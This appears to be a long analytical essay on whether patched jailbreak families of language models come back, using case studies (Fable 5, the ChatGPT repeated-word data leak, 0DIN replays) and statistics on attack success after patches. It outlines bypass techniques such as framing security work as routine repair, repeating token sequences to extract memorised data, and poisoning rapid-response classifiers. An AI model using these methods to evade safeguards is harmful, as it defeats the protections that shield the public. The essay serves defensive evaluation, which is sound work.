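People who attack AI models also learn from their attempts. A refusal or a partial answer can show them which part of a prompt to change, and a patch can show them what the developer has noticed. Because testers may therefore change their methods later, a run of failed variants is evidence only about the methods they were using at the time.

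Ecologists correct for a similar bias when they search more thoroughly near places where they have already found a species. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives less weight to finds in places that were more likely to be sampled, so a find in a place five times as likely to be sampled counts a fifth as much. A red team that follows hunches doesn't know these probabilities. *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests a more practical check, comparing predictions with results while the search is still going on. A red team could predict how many new working variants it will find in its next 500 attempts, then make the attempts and measure its error. If it keeps finding more than it predicted, a developer shouldn't rely on its estimate of what remains.

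### Removing a flaw and blocking a prompt

A good software fix removes a flaw at its cause. If a program writes past the end of a block of memory because it never checks a length, adding the check stops every input that exploited its absence. Kim and colleagues count flaws on this basis, treating two reports as the same defect if one minimal fix would repair both. Once a defect is repaired this way, its discovery rate on fixed systems falls to zero.

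Jailbreak patches rarely offer the same assurance. Retraining a model or adding a classifier usually blocks a region of inputs whose edges nobody can fully map, so a differently worded prompt may fall just outside it. Engineers often have no single flaw to repair, such as a missing length check. Safeguards can still improve a great deal. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which suggests that patches mostly make discovery slower and harder.

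The contrast is less sharp for groups of related flaws, and a jailbreak family is more like such a group than like a single missing check. In 2015 researchers disclosed several vulnerabilities in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files. One of them let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a message. Herr and colleagues note that the patch for the original flaw left many related ones unfixed, and that people later rediscovered several of them.

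Rediscovery rates for software describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, whereas a developer wants to know what happens after a patch. It would be a mistake to use 12.7% as the chance that a patched family comes back. The figure is better evidence about whether others already know a jailbreak on the day it is patched. If a second party reports roughly one serious flaw in eight before the fix is public, others may well know a jailbreak by the time its developer hears of it. Those people would have a working prompt to start from when they look for a way around the patch. A developer could count duplicate reports in the days before it patches, as a rough sign of how easily people find the idea.

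Many people take months to install a software update, and attackers can keep using the old flaw against them in the meantime. A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can avoid this delay by patching the model for everyone at once. It loses that advantage if it keeps older, unpatched versions available or has released the model's weights for others to run. Ablon and Bogart found exploits that no longer worked on the latest version of a program but still worked on earlier ones. They also found exploits for products that nobody maintained any more, which they call immortal.

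## What the record of deployed models shows after a patch

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often one jailbreak family succeeded before and after a patch, although the months after a patch should be easy to study when every user gets it at once. The public record consists mainly of prompts that people shared online, one firm's replay of its old jailbreaks on new models, and a few incidents that companies or jailbreakers have described.

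### Shared prompts and an ageing detector

*JailbreaksOverTime* tracks how jailbreaks changed between February and December 2023, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. The researchers trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, and did not update it afterwards. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

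The rising miss rate largely reflects which of 76 prompts from the Jailbreak Chat site were popular in a given month, rather than how fast people invent new jailbreaks. The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten a day from those prompts. Half the draws represent newcomers, who tend to pick the prompts with the most votes, and half represent experienced users, who tend to pick those whose votes are rising fastest. A prompt enters the simulation only on the day its votes peak, so its earlier use is missing. The simulated users only copy existing prompts, so the miss rate can't show how much of real jailbreak use is copying.

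Votes are also a doubtful sign that a patch has worked. Users could withdraw their vote when a prompt stopped working, but many probably never went back to the site, so a prompt that no longer worked could have stayed near the top of the list.

The collection does contain a few jailbreaks from real conversations. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a set of conversations that people had with a public chatbot, and the researchers had to remove any jailbreaks first. To find them, they ran the prompts through a small open model and read the 1,200 that got a harmful answer, of which 54 were jailbreaks. That is about one in 365 conversations, and the true share is probably higher because they didn't read the prompts that the model answered harmlessly.

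When real jailbreaks are this rare, false alarms can far outnumber them even at a very low false-alarm rate. At the strictest setting in the study, a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, or 1,000 per million. If a patched jailbreak family still succeeded ten times in a million conversations, the developer would have to find those ten among about 1,000 false alarms.

Even the 5.5% average could include a blind spot like the one in Borno's polio surveillance. A single prompt that made up 5.5% of all use and got past the detector every time would produce that figure.

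Retraining helps as long as jailbreaks change slowly. The detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks when it was retrained every week on its own past decisions, compared with about 4% when it was not retrained. But any jailbreak it misses goes into the next round of training as an example of a harmless request. When the detector started with only a week of human labels and was retrained monthly, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when humans labelled everything.

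The researchers also built a monitor that looks at behaviour instead of wording. When a conversation produces a harmful answer, the monitor separates the jailbreak from the request, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and raises an alarm if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. They tested both systems on jailbreaks that were not in the collection, generated by the automatic search programs AutoDAN and GCG.

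| Share of jailbreaks caught | Collected jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector retrained weekly | 99.8% | 10% | 14% |
| Monitor that tests behaviour | 95.9% | 51% | 79% |

The figures for AutoDAN and GCG, and all of those for the monitor, count only jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer.

The worked example for independent discovery used an invented detection probability of 10% as its pessimistic case, which now looks realistic for unfamiliar attacks. Any attack that works after a patch has already got past the updated safeguards, so a developer whose monitoring relies on the same classifier should probably assume a detection probability closer to 10% than to 99.8%. Even these results may overstate the detector's performance, since the study assumes that attackers don't know about it and don't adapt.

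*JailbreaksOverTime* argues that a new jailbreak missed on its first use will soon be caught if it is effective and becomes popular. This is reasonable for a prompt that people share, but it doesn't apply to one that someone uses a few times and keeps private.

*Do Anything Now*, the study that followed groups of prompts across platforms, is better evidence about copying and invention because it collected prompts that people had posted. One of the most effective had been online for more than 240 days. It may not have worked for all that time, but people could still copy it, so the supply of copies can outlast a quiet period of several months. The study also found 28 accounts that had kept improving jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, and people that persistent are unlikely to give up because one version stops working.

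The study also tested old prompts after OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023. The most effective one succeeded about 48% of the time, but changing a tenth of its words brought that back up to about 86%. A developer that reran only the original wording would have overestimated the improvement. Developers could still easily make this mistake, but the numbers are mainly of historical interest because models then had much weaker safeguards than the best ones today.

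The two studies also differ in what they count. When *JailbreaksOverTime* reused the other study's collection, it started with 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks and kept only about 900. The dropped prompts included 1,036 role-plays from a single website. Most were long stories meant to produce explicit content, and they couldn't be reused for other requests. Both choices are defensible, but the totals differ by a factor of about three. If a developer changed its definition halfway through a quiet period, a jailbreak family could appear to fade even if people's behavior hadn't changed.

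### Old jailbreaks on new models

0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tests each new model against its catalogue of jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 (30% fewer) and 11 on Fable 5 (88% fewer than on Opus 4.8).

This is a form of challenge testing, and it avoids the main weakness of waiting for reports, because 0DIN knows that somebody tried the jailbreaks. The fall from 130 working jailbreaks to 11 is good evidence that Anthropic's safeguards improved a lot. But those 11 still worked on the new model without any new research, which is evidence against assuming that old jailbreaks stop working with each release.

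But the counts compare models rather than follow individual patches. Hall doesn't say which jailbreaks Anthropic had tried to fix, or whether the 11 were all among the earlier 130. If they were, about 8% survived both releases. If some were not, jailbreaks that had failed on an older model worked on a newer one, which would be a much stronger reason not to declare a family over. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives some reason to expect this, because most of the prompts it tested worked on only some models.

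Some of the fall may also come from how the catalogue was compiled. Jailbreaks enter it by working on an existing model, so it is tuned to older models and would probably do worse on a new one even without any patches. The catalogue's size is not reported, so the counts can't be converted into success rates. The number of times 0DIN tried each jailbreak is also unreported, which matters because a jailbreak that works 20% of the time would fail a single try 80% of the time.

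The Fable 5 figure is the least certain of the three, because Anthropic suspended the model three days after its release. Hall calls 11 a minimum and expects the number to rise, but 0DIN doesn't seem to have published a later count. The post also advertises a scanner that 0DIN sells for testing models against known attacks, so the company benefits if readers conclude that old jailbreaks remain a threat. That is no reason to disbelieve the counts, which are quite flattering to Anthropic, but an independent replay with a fixed list of attacks and a stated number of attempts would be far more useful.

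### The Fable 5 patch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards therefore have to block abilities that the underlying model already has. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company's own teams, private organisations and the US and UK governments had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

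Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards. Anthropic disputed this in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, saying that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

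Yet by 12 June the US government had a report in which Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. The review may have missed those conversations, or they may have fallen outside its scope. Most likely, Anthropic wouldn't have counted them because it doesn't consider what the researchers obtained to be dangerous. Either way, a review that finds nothing can be accurate by its own definition and still omit the jailbreak that takes the model offline.

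The government's order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Hall attributes the order to Pliny's jailbreak, but Anthropic, which reviewed the evidence with the government, attributes it to the Amazon report.

According to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. The researchers then turned the results into test scripts in several manual steps. Some of the flaws in the code were already public, and the researchers had planted others. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

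Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only let through requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution.

Anthropic patched the reported technique within about two weeks by training a new classifier, which blocks it more than 99% of the time. There is no published figure for how many attempts or rewordings that rate covers, and it applies only to that technique. The technique belongs to a wider family of ways to make a security task look like routine programming, which leaves a lot of room for variation.

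There is some evidence that the patch covers more than the original wording. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour described in the report, and it now flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. These false alarms inconvenience users, but they suggest that the blocked region extends well beyond the prompts in the report, because a patch that matched only those prompts would rarely flag harmless requests.

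Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the patch. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". The Amazon researchers got past the earlier version, so this judgement doesn't establish whether the new one has closed off the family of techniques.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed as a condition of the return to report misuse, search for weaknesses in its own security and involve the government in later launches.

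### What would count as a return

After Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. They should block all requests for things like malware and, for now, high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as writing exploits. Anthropic considers a request to find a vulnerability low-risk, and often allows it, if other widely available models could find the same flaw. Otherwise, it wants the request blocked. The classifiers are supposed to allow requests to fix simple or known flaws.

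By this standard, most of what the Amazon researchers obtained was low-risk. If a case means any success with the reported technique, the less than 1% that gets through could produce new cases every day. If a case means harmful help with an attack, the family may never have had one, even before the patch. Anthropic could then truthfully have declared the outbreak over on the day the family was discovered, but the declaration would have been useless. Anthropic's draft severity scale is partly an attempt to make such distinctions explicit.

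What counts as harmful also changes over time. If only Fable 5 can find a vulnerability today, any cheap model may be able to find it next year, and the same answer would then stop counting as harmful. The number of harmful cases could therefore fall because the patch worked or because other models caught up.

The patched system is unlikely to stay the same either. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms, and in August 2026 it changed Fable 5's separate biology safeguards to let through more legitimate research. Loosening a classifier is sensible if it blocks useful work, but it could let an old technique work again. Quiet months before such a change are weaker evidence about the system people use afterwards. The developer could deal with this by rerunning the patched jailbreaks after every update.

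### Five months without a reported return

Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reports a researcher's claim that he partly got past the safeguards two days after the model's return. The site attributes the story to online rumours. The researcher kept changing the context over a long series of exchanges, and he found the system hard to force reliably. Nothing in the account suggests that he used the technique from the Amazon report, so even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the patch failed.

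By early December, five months after Fable 5 returned, nobody seems to have publicly reported that the patched technique works again. The model was available for about three days before the suspension and 157 days after its return, and the only sighting came in the first three days. Smith and Solow's test for extinct species gives 3/160, or 0.019, which would normally be strong evidence that something had changed, but it is easy to read too much into the lack of reports.

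Something had changed, but not necessarily the technique's success rate. A famous new model attracts far more attention in its first three days than in an average week in October. The original finding also came from a large company's researchers comparing several models, and such comparisons don't happen at a steady rate.

An even simpler reason to expect silence is that attackers have little to gain from making this technique work on Fable 5, because other models would find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Researchers also have less reason to try, since they already know about the technique and would probably get more credit for something new.

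The absence of public reports after a patch is stronger evidence that a technique no longer works if a working version would probably have been reported. Suppose an observer is initially 50% confident that the patch stopped every version of the technique, and five months pass without a public report. If a working version had an 80% chance of being reported publicly in that time, the observer's confidence should rise to 83%. If the chance was only 20%, it should rise to 56%. Both reporting rates are invented, but the lower one seems closer to the truth for a technique that hardly anyone needs.

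Anthropic has better information than the public because researchers can send it jailbreaks through the HackerOne programme and it can look at its own traffic. Its quiet period may therefore have ended long ago without anyone outside knowing. A lack of published reports doesn't show that Anthropic has received none.

The company also began monitoring more closely when it introduced the patch. This makes any period without reports since then more informative, but it makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable, because an increase in reports could come from better monitoring rather than more jailbreaks.

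Stored conversations can help identify jailbreaks that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that it can study jailbreaks. If it discovers a new variant, it can search those conversations for earlier uses, much as Lewnard and colleagues tested stored swabs for mpox. But if it deletes the data after 30 days, it can search only the most recent month of a five-month quiet period. For the other four months, it has to rely on whatever its older classifiers recognised. A developer that wants to make end-of-outbreak claims could keep a small random sample for longer, though that would reduce customers' privacy.

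The behaviour monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime* raises an alarm only when a jailbreak works for several kinds of harm. The Amazon technique seems to have worked for only one kind of task, so such a monitor would probably have missed it.

### A data leak that came back in another form

In an older case, a technique used on ChatGPT returned after a patch. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it stop and output text memorised in training, including some people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published the finding in November, after the usual 90-day wait. ChatGPT then began to block such requests.

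In January 2024, researchers at Dropbox reported that OpenAI's block covered repetitions of a single token (a word or part of a word), but that repeating a short sequence of tokens could still produce memorised text. This variant appeared within about two months of the original attack's publication. OpenAI then extended the block.

Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues had already explained why this might happen. They distinguished the exploit, asking the model to repeat a word, from the underlying vulnerability, that the model had memorised parts of its training data and could be made to reveal them. Blocking the request is much easier than removing the memorised text. A developer that counted only attempts with a single repeated word could have recorded an unbroken quiet period while a close variant worked.

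The second discovery came from Dropbox researchers who already knew that repetition could disrupt the model. They had described a related effect of repeated characters earlier in 2023, before the better-known leak became public. Publicity about the first exploit may also have encouraged them to test the patch. Copying and independent discovery are hard to tell apart in a case like this, but either way the developer faced the same family of techniques in a form that the first patch didn't cover.

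This example can't support a general estimate of how often patched techniques return. People remember the leak partly because it came back, and a patch that worked would have attracted much less attention. A fair estimate would need a list of patches drawn up in advance, with the same follow-up for each.

### A universal jailbreak that its finder withheld

In September 2025, an independent safety researcher was generating examples of misbehaving AI agents to train a monitor, and noticed that the prompt used to generate them could be turned into a universal jailbreak. Making the jailbreak took only a few hours. The researcher contacted the affected developers where possible, and in 2026 described the jailbreak in general terms but withheld the prompt.

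This jailbreak was different from the one Anthropic patched in Fable 5, and Fable 5 was not among the 23 models in the main test. It drew fully harmful answers to between 84% and 100% of the test requests on the nine most vulnerable models, and none from the three recent Claude models that the researcher tried.

Some developers fixed the problem, while others released new models that were still vulnerable. Grok 4 had been one of the easiest models to jailbreak in late 2025, but in later tests it gave fully harmful answers to only 11% of requests. The researcher couldn't confirm whether its developer had patched this jailbreak or simply improved its safeguards.

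A powerful jailbreak therefore existed for months without any public trace of the prompt. The researcher withheld it to prevent harm, whereas the attacker in the withholding model saves a jailbreak to profit from it later. In either case, someone relying on public reports couldn't have known that the jailbreak existed.

Withholding the prompt didn't keep the idea out of circulation either. Every technique in it had been public for years, and Pliny independently published a jailbreak built on a similar idea soon afterwards. Two independent discoveries are far too few to estimate a rate of discovery, but they make a rate of zero hard to defend for any family of jailbreaks that people can assemble from published techniques.

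## Controlled tests of whether patched techniques return

In a controlled test of a patched jailbreak, researchers can count the attempts, choose who makes them and decide how much the attackers know about the patch. Results so far suggest that a good patch blocks most close variants of a technique, but skilled attackers who keep adapting usually find another way to jailbreak the model.

### Learning a family from one example

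Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer that has seen only a few examples of a jailbreak family could block the rest of it. The models are now obsolete, but the design is still useful. They chose six families, including one that encodes the harmful request and one that builds up to it over a long conversation. For each family they prepared two sets of test attacks. One set used the same variants as the examples, with different harmful requests. The other used variants the defence had never seen, such as a different encoding.

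In the most effective defence, a language model took one successful jailbreak from each family and wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at various harmful requests. The researchers mixed these with harmless requests from real users and retrained a classifier on the mixture. They then set its threshold to keep refusals at their old level, so that it couldn't appear to improve just by blocking more requests.

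After one example per family, attacks using familiar variants succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using unseen variants 93.6% less often. Without the imitations, 12% of attacks across both sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier had all of them. Another defence, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well on familiar variants but lost much more of its effectiveness on unseen ones, as one would expect from a patch that captures a jailbreak's wording but not its idea.

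The experiment is good evidence that a patch can cover far more than the prompts a developer has seen. But a 93.6% reduction in success rate doesn't eliminate a family of jailbreaks. If an unseen variant worked half the time before the patch, it would work 3.2% of the time afterwards, and 100 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success.

Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model gives it. A jailbreak family that nobody detects would provide no examples to learn from. The researchers prepared the unseen variants in advance, so nobody searched the updated classifier for gaps. They warn that attackers who know how the defence works might be able to design around it.

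*Rapid Poison* reports that production systems, including Anthropic's, now use rapid response, and that attackers can corrupt the examples the classifier learns from. The classifier may then block harmless requests or let certain jailbreaks through. An automatic update could therefore make a family of jailbreaks work again when the developer thinks it has just patched it.

### Attackers who adapt after the patch

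Tests that use a fixed list of prompts don't account for attackers learning from refusals. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that defences with strong results on fixed benchmarks have been defeated once attackers could adapt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports the same pattern in its own tests of two adaptive attacks. The attacker learned more about the defence's weaknesses from each failed attempt, without the defence learning anything about the attacker. The paper proposes a defence that also learns from the attacks it meets.

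*DARWIN* (2026) updates both the attacker and the classifier in rounds. An automated attacker adds new strategies to its collection and learns which to try after a failure, and the classifier then trains on the resulting attacks. A developer could use such a loop to see whether a family of techniques is running out of new variants. If the attacker found 40 working variants in the first round, ten in the second and two in the third, the classifier would seem to be covering the family faster than the attacker could extend it. This would still be evidence about only one attacker, and searches can pick up again after a decline, as one did in the Windows experiment.

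*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) tests a repaired defence more strictly. The researchers broke a published jailbreak detector with an attack designed around it, built a replacement, and then attacked the replacement with full knowledge of how it worked. They refined each prompt automatically for up to 600 rounds. A developer could run a similar test by showing its testers exactly what a patch changed. This would be harder than the attacks a patch usually faces, because most real attackers would know less, although a determined attacker might continue past 600 rounds.

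### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures safeguards partly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the experts found one in every system they tested. The first comparison below comes from that report, and the others from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies.

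| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| The same model, biological misuse compared with other harmful requests | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The experts used an already public technique on the older of the two models in the first row, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the newer one. Blocking known techniques therefore seems to have delayed these experts by only hours, although AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

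The other two rows show why a developer shouldn't extend a claim about one kind of request to another. A family could be useless for biological misuse and still work within minutes for requests the company guards against less heavily. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

Davies acknowledges that these times are rough. If experts need seven hours on average to find a jailbreak, only seven hours of expert searching a month worldwide would produce the invented rate of one discovery a month used in the earlier worked example. The seven-hour average covers jailbreaks of every kind, so the rate for a single family would be lower.

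AISI's more recent tests come closer to showing what happens after a patch. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how effective the final version was. The update may have worked well, but without a valid retest it is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

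AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security site Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. A new universal jailbreak may rest on a different idea, so it doesn't prove that a patched family has returned. But a developer has little reason to declare the family over if the testers who found the original attacks expect to find similar ones.

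### What a run of failures proves

Challenge testing gives a developer something to count besides quiet days. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three, an upper limit of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Some formulas give slightly higher limits. For a grading error that never occurred in 100 trials, Timm and colleagues report a range of 0 to 3.7%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3%. Their limit is higher mainly because their range is two-sided.

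Even a 1% success rate matters because attackers can try more than once. If a patch blocks 99% of attempts, as Anthropic reports for the one on Fable 5, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The table shows what different numbers of failures would rule out.

| Failures in the test, with no successes | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts at that rate |
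|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,800 | 0.05% | 5% |

To be confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the developer needs about 5,800 failed test attempts, or 58 for each attempt the attacker might make. An automated test could produce that many quickly. The earlier model, even with perfect detection, required 113 quiet months for 95% confidence that the next six would also be quiet. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a test measures the chance that an attempt works, not how often people will make one.

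A developer needs an estimate of attempts as well as a test of the patch. If people make 10,000 attempts a month with a patched family of techniques, a success rate just under 1% would allow almost 100 successes a month. With ten attempts a month, the same rate would allow about one success every ten months. The developer's logs may provide the estimate if its classifier recognises the attempts it blocks.

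The same calculation works with money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post about the tests by Timm and colleagues, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with their tools would probably cost more than $14,000, and says that finding none is "not a certificate of safety". If a team spends $30,000 without finding a jailbreak, and each dollar is equally likely to produce one, the average cost of finding one is probably above $10,000. That cost would help deter a casual attacker, but not a well-funded group.

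### Attempts that are not independent

The calculations above are wrong when attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a tester writes 300 prompts by rewording ten ideas, and the versions of each idea either all work or all fail. The test then contains only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit on the success rate is 26%, not 1%. A developer with a limited number of attempts learns the most by spreading them over as many ideas as possible.

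The attacker's 63% has the same weakness. A patch that blocks 99% of attempts might let one prompt in 100 through every time and always block the other 99. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 100 times would have a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries 100 different prompts would have a 63% chance. An attacker who learns could do better. If the chance of success per attempt rises from 1% to 2% after 50 failures, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts becomes 78%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes automated attackers that learn this way, within a session and between sessions.

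Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, looked at what happens when someone repeats exactly the same prompt. Survival analysis is a set of methods for studying how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. Here the event is a jailbreak, and the number of attempts takes the place of time. Topol tried 60 harmful requests on each of three small open models, stopping at the first success or after ten failures. The reported survival rates imply these counts:

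| Model | First success in attempts 1–5 | First success in attempts 6–10 | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 26 | 5 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 5 | 1 | 54 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 2 | 2 | 56 |

The hazard is the chance that the next attempt works, given that all the earlier ones failed. It fell sharply for Phi-3 Mini, where the first five attempts broke 43% of the requests and the next five broke 15% of those that remained. Topol describes the hazard for the other two models as largely constant, but with only six successes on one and four on the other, a constant hazard would be hard to tell from a falling one.

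Topol suggests that Phi-3 Mini's safeguards weaken during the early attempts. A simpler explanation is that some requests are easier than others. Suppose half the requests work on 30% of attempts and the other half never work. The first attempt would succeed on 15% of requests. By the eleventh, nearly all the easy requests would already have succeeded, and the hazard (the success rate among requests that haven't yet succeeded) would be below 1%, even though no request had become harder. A developer that sees successes decline during a test could easily mistake this for evidence that a patch is working.

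Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use these differences between requests to predict what would happen in a longer attack. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this leads to a simple rule:

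Share unbroken after N attempts = share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^s

The researchers estimate s, which describes how quickly the remaining requests are broken, from how many times each request succeeded in the first n attempts. If 100 attempts at each request break 60% of them and s is 0.4, the share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 0.40 × 0.1^0.4, or 16%, so the attack would break 84%. Wrongly assuming that all the requests were equally difficult would give a prediction of almost 100%, while treating every request that had survived 100 attempts as unbreakable would give about 60%.

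Feng and colleagues tested their method, SABER, on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attacks, two models and two automated graders. They made 100 attempts per request and predicted the share of requests that 1,000 attempts would break. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method that assumes a request not yet broken never will be. The largest error was about six points, when SABER predicted 83% and the true figure was 89%. One attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a test with one attempt per request would have ranked them in the wrong order.

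This is strong evidence that a developer can predict the results of a long attack from a short one if the attack and the system stay the same. It is less useful for a family that appears to be finished, because SABER estimates s from the pattern of successes and can't do so when a test has none. The developer can then use only the rule of three and what it knows about how varied its attempts were.

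### Testers who are weaker than the attackers

A run of failures by testers is also weak evidence about people who are better at jailbreaking. After 300 failures, the testers' success rate is probably below 1%, but an attacker whose attempts are ten times as likely to work could have a success rate of nearly 10%. At that rate, the attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

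A tenfold difference is plausible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold. This is a count of jailbreaks, not a success rate per attempt, but it suggests that a test by beginners could badly underestimate the risk from experts.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, measured this effect by having AI models attack one another. They tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs, using two automated attacks that imitate human persuasion. The attackers were open models whose safety training the researchers had removed so that they wouldn't refuse. Each attack could make up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

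An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Attackers did well against models that scored about the same or lower, but their success fell quickly once the target scored higher. The researchers measured this gap by converting each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and subtracting the target's from the attacker's. An attacker scoring 60% against a target scoring 80% has a gap of about −1. Success rates stayed under 20% when the gap was below −3.5.

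A developer that tests a patch with a weak automated attacker could therefore see a long run of failed attacks that mostly reflects the attacker's limits. The developer should use the strongest attacker available and repeat the test when a better one appears. Attack success doesn't depend only on capability, though, since some early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted.

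Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute is more sceptical. In data from a public competition, the target models' scores on a different test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The two results may be compatible, because developers defend commercial systems to such different degrees that any effect of capability could be hard to see. Panfilov and colleagues' prediction assumes that human ability stays fixed. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more complex as defences improve, and people can now use strong models to help write them.

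### Whether the discovery rate is constant

The earlier model assumed that people discover working jailbreaks at a constant average rate. That rate is the number of attempts in a given period multiplied by the chance that each one works, and neither is likely to stay constant for long. The chance per attempt can fall as attackers use up the easy variants, or rise as they learn about the patch. The number of attempts depends on how much people want what the jailbreak unlocks.

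A constant rate may still be a reasonable approximation over a few weeks if neither the safeguards nor the attackers' tools change much. SABER's accuracy supports a slightly different assumption, that each request has a fixed success rate under one method of attack. Neither justifies applying a rate from one model release to the next. A developer would do better to restart its estimate and rerun the challenge test after each major release, including releases by other companies.

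OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a process that could support such tests. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, blocks it and tests it again. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks before release, and planned to continue the search afterwards. Computing time does not measure the number of independent attempts, however. To derive an upper limit on the success rate from the search, an outsider would need to know how many distinct ideas it tried and how it chose them.

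### What laboratory tests leave out

A tester may stop once the model has given a harmful answer, but an attacker needs accurate answers that add up to a finished plan. OpenAI argues that serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so finding a separate jailbreak for each one would quickly become impractical. If a task takes 50 exchanges and a jailbreak has a 90% chance of working on each, the chance of finishing without a refusal is only 0.5%. Real attackers can often retry after a refusal, which makes the obstacle smaller. A universal jailbreak that works almost every time would remove most of it, so OpenAI concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks.

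Laboratory tests can also make a family's return look earlier or later than it will be, because testers and attackers have different motives. Testers keep trying a patched technique because it's their job, even when attackers have moved on to an easier model. But testers usually stop when their time or budget runs out, whereas someone who badly wants one particular answer might keep going for months.

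Many tests also switch off part of the defence. OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation in the GPT-5.6 card deliberately leaves out the classifiers that protect the model in real use. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure only the model's refusals, which are one part of what an attacker would have to get past. OpenAI also monitors activity after the fact and is stricter with accounts it considers high-risk.

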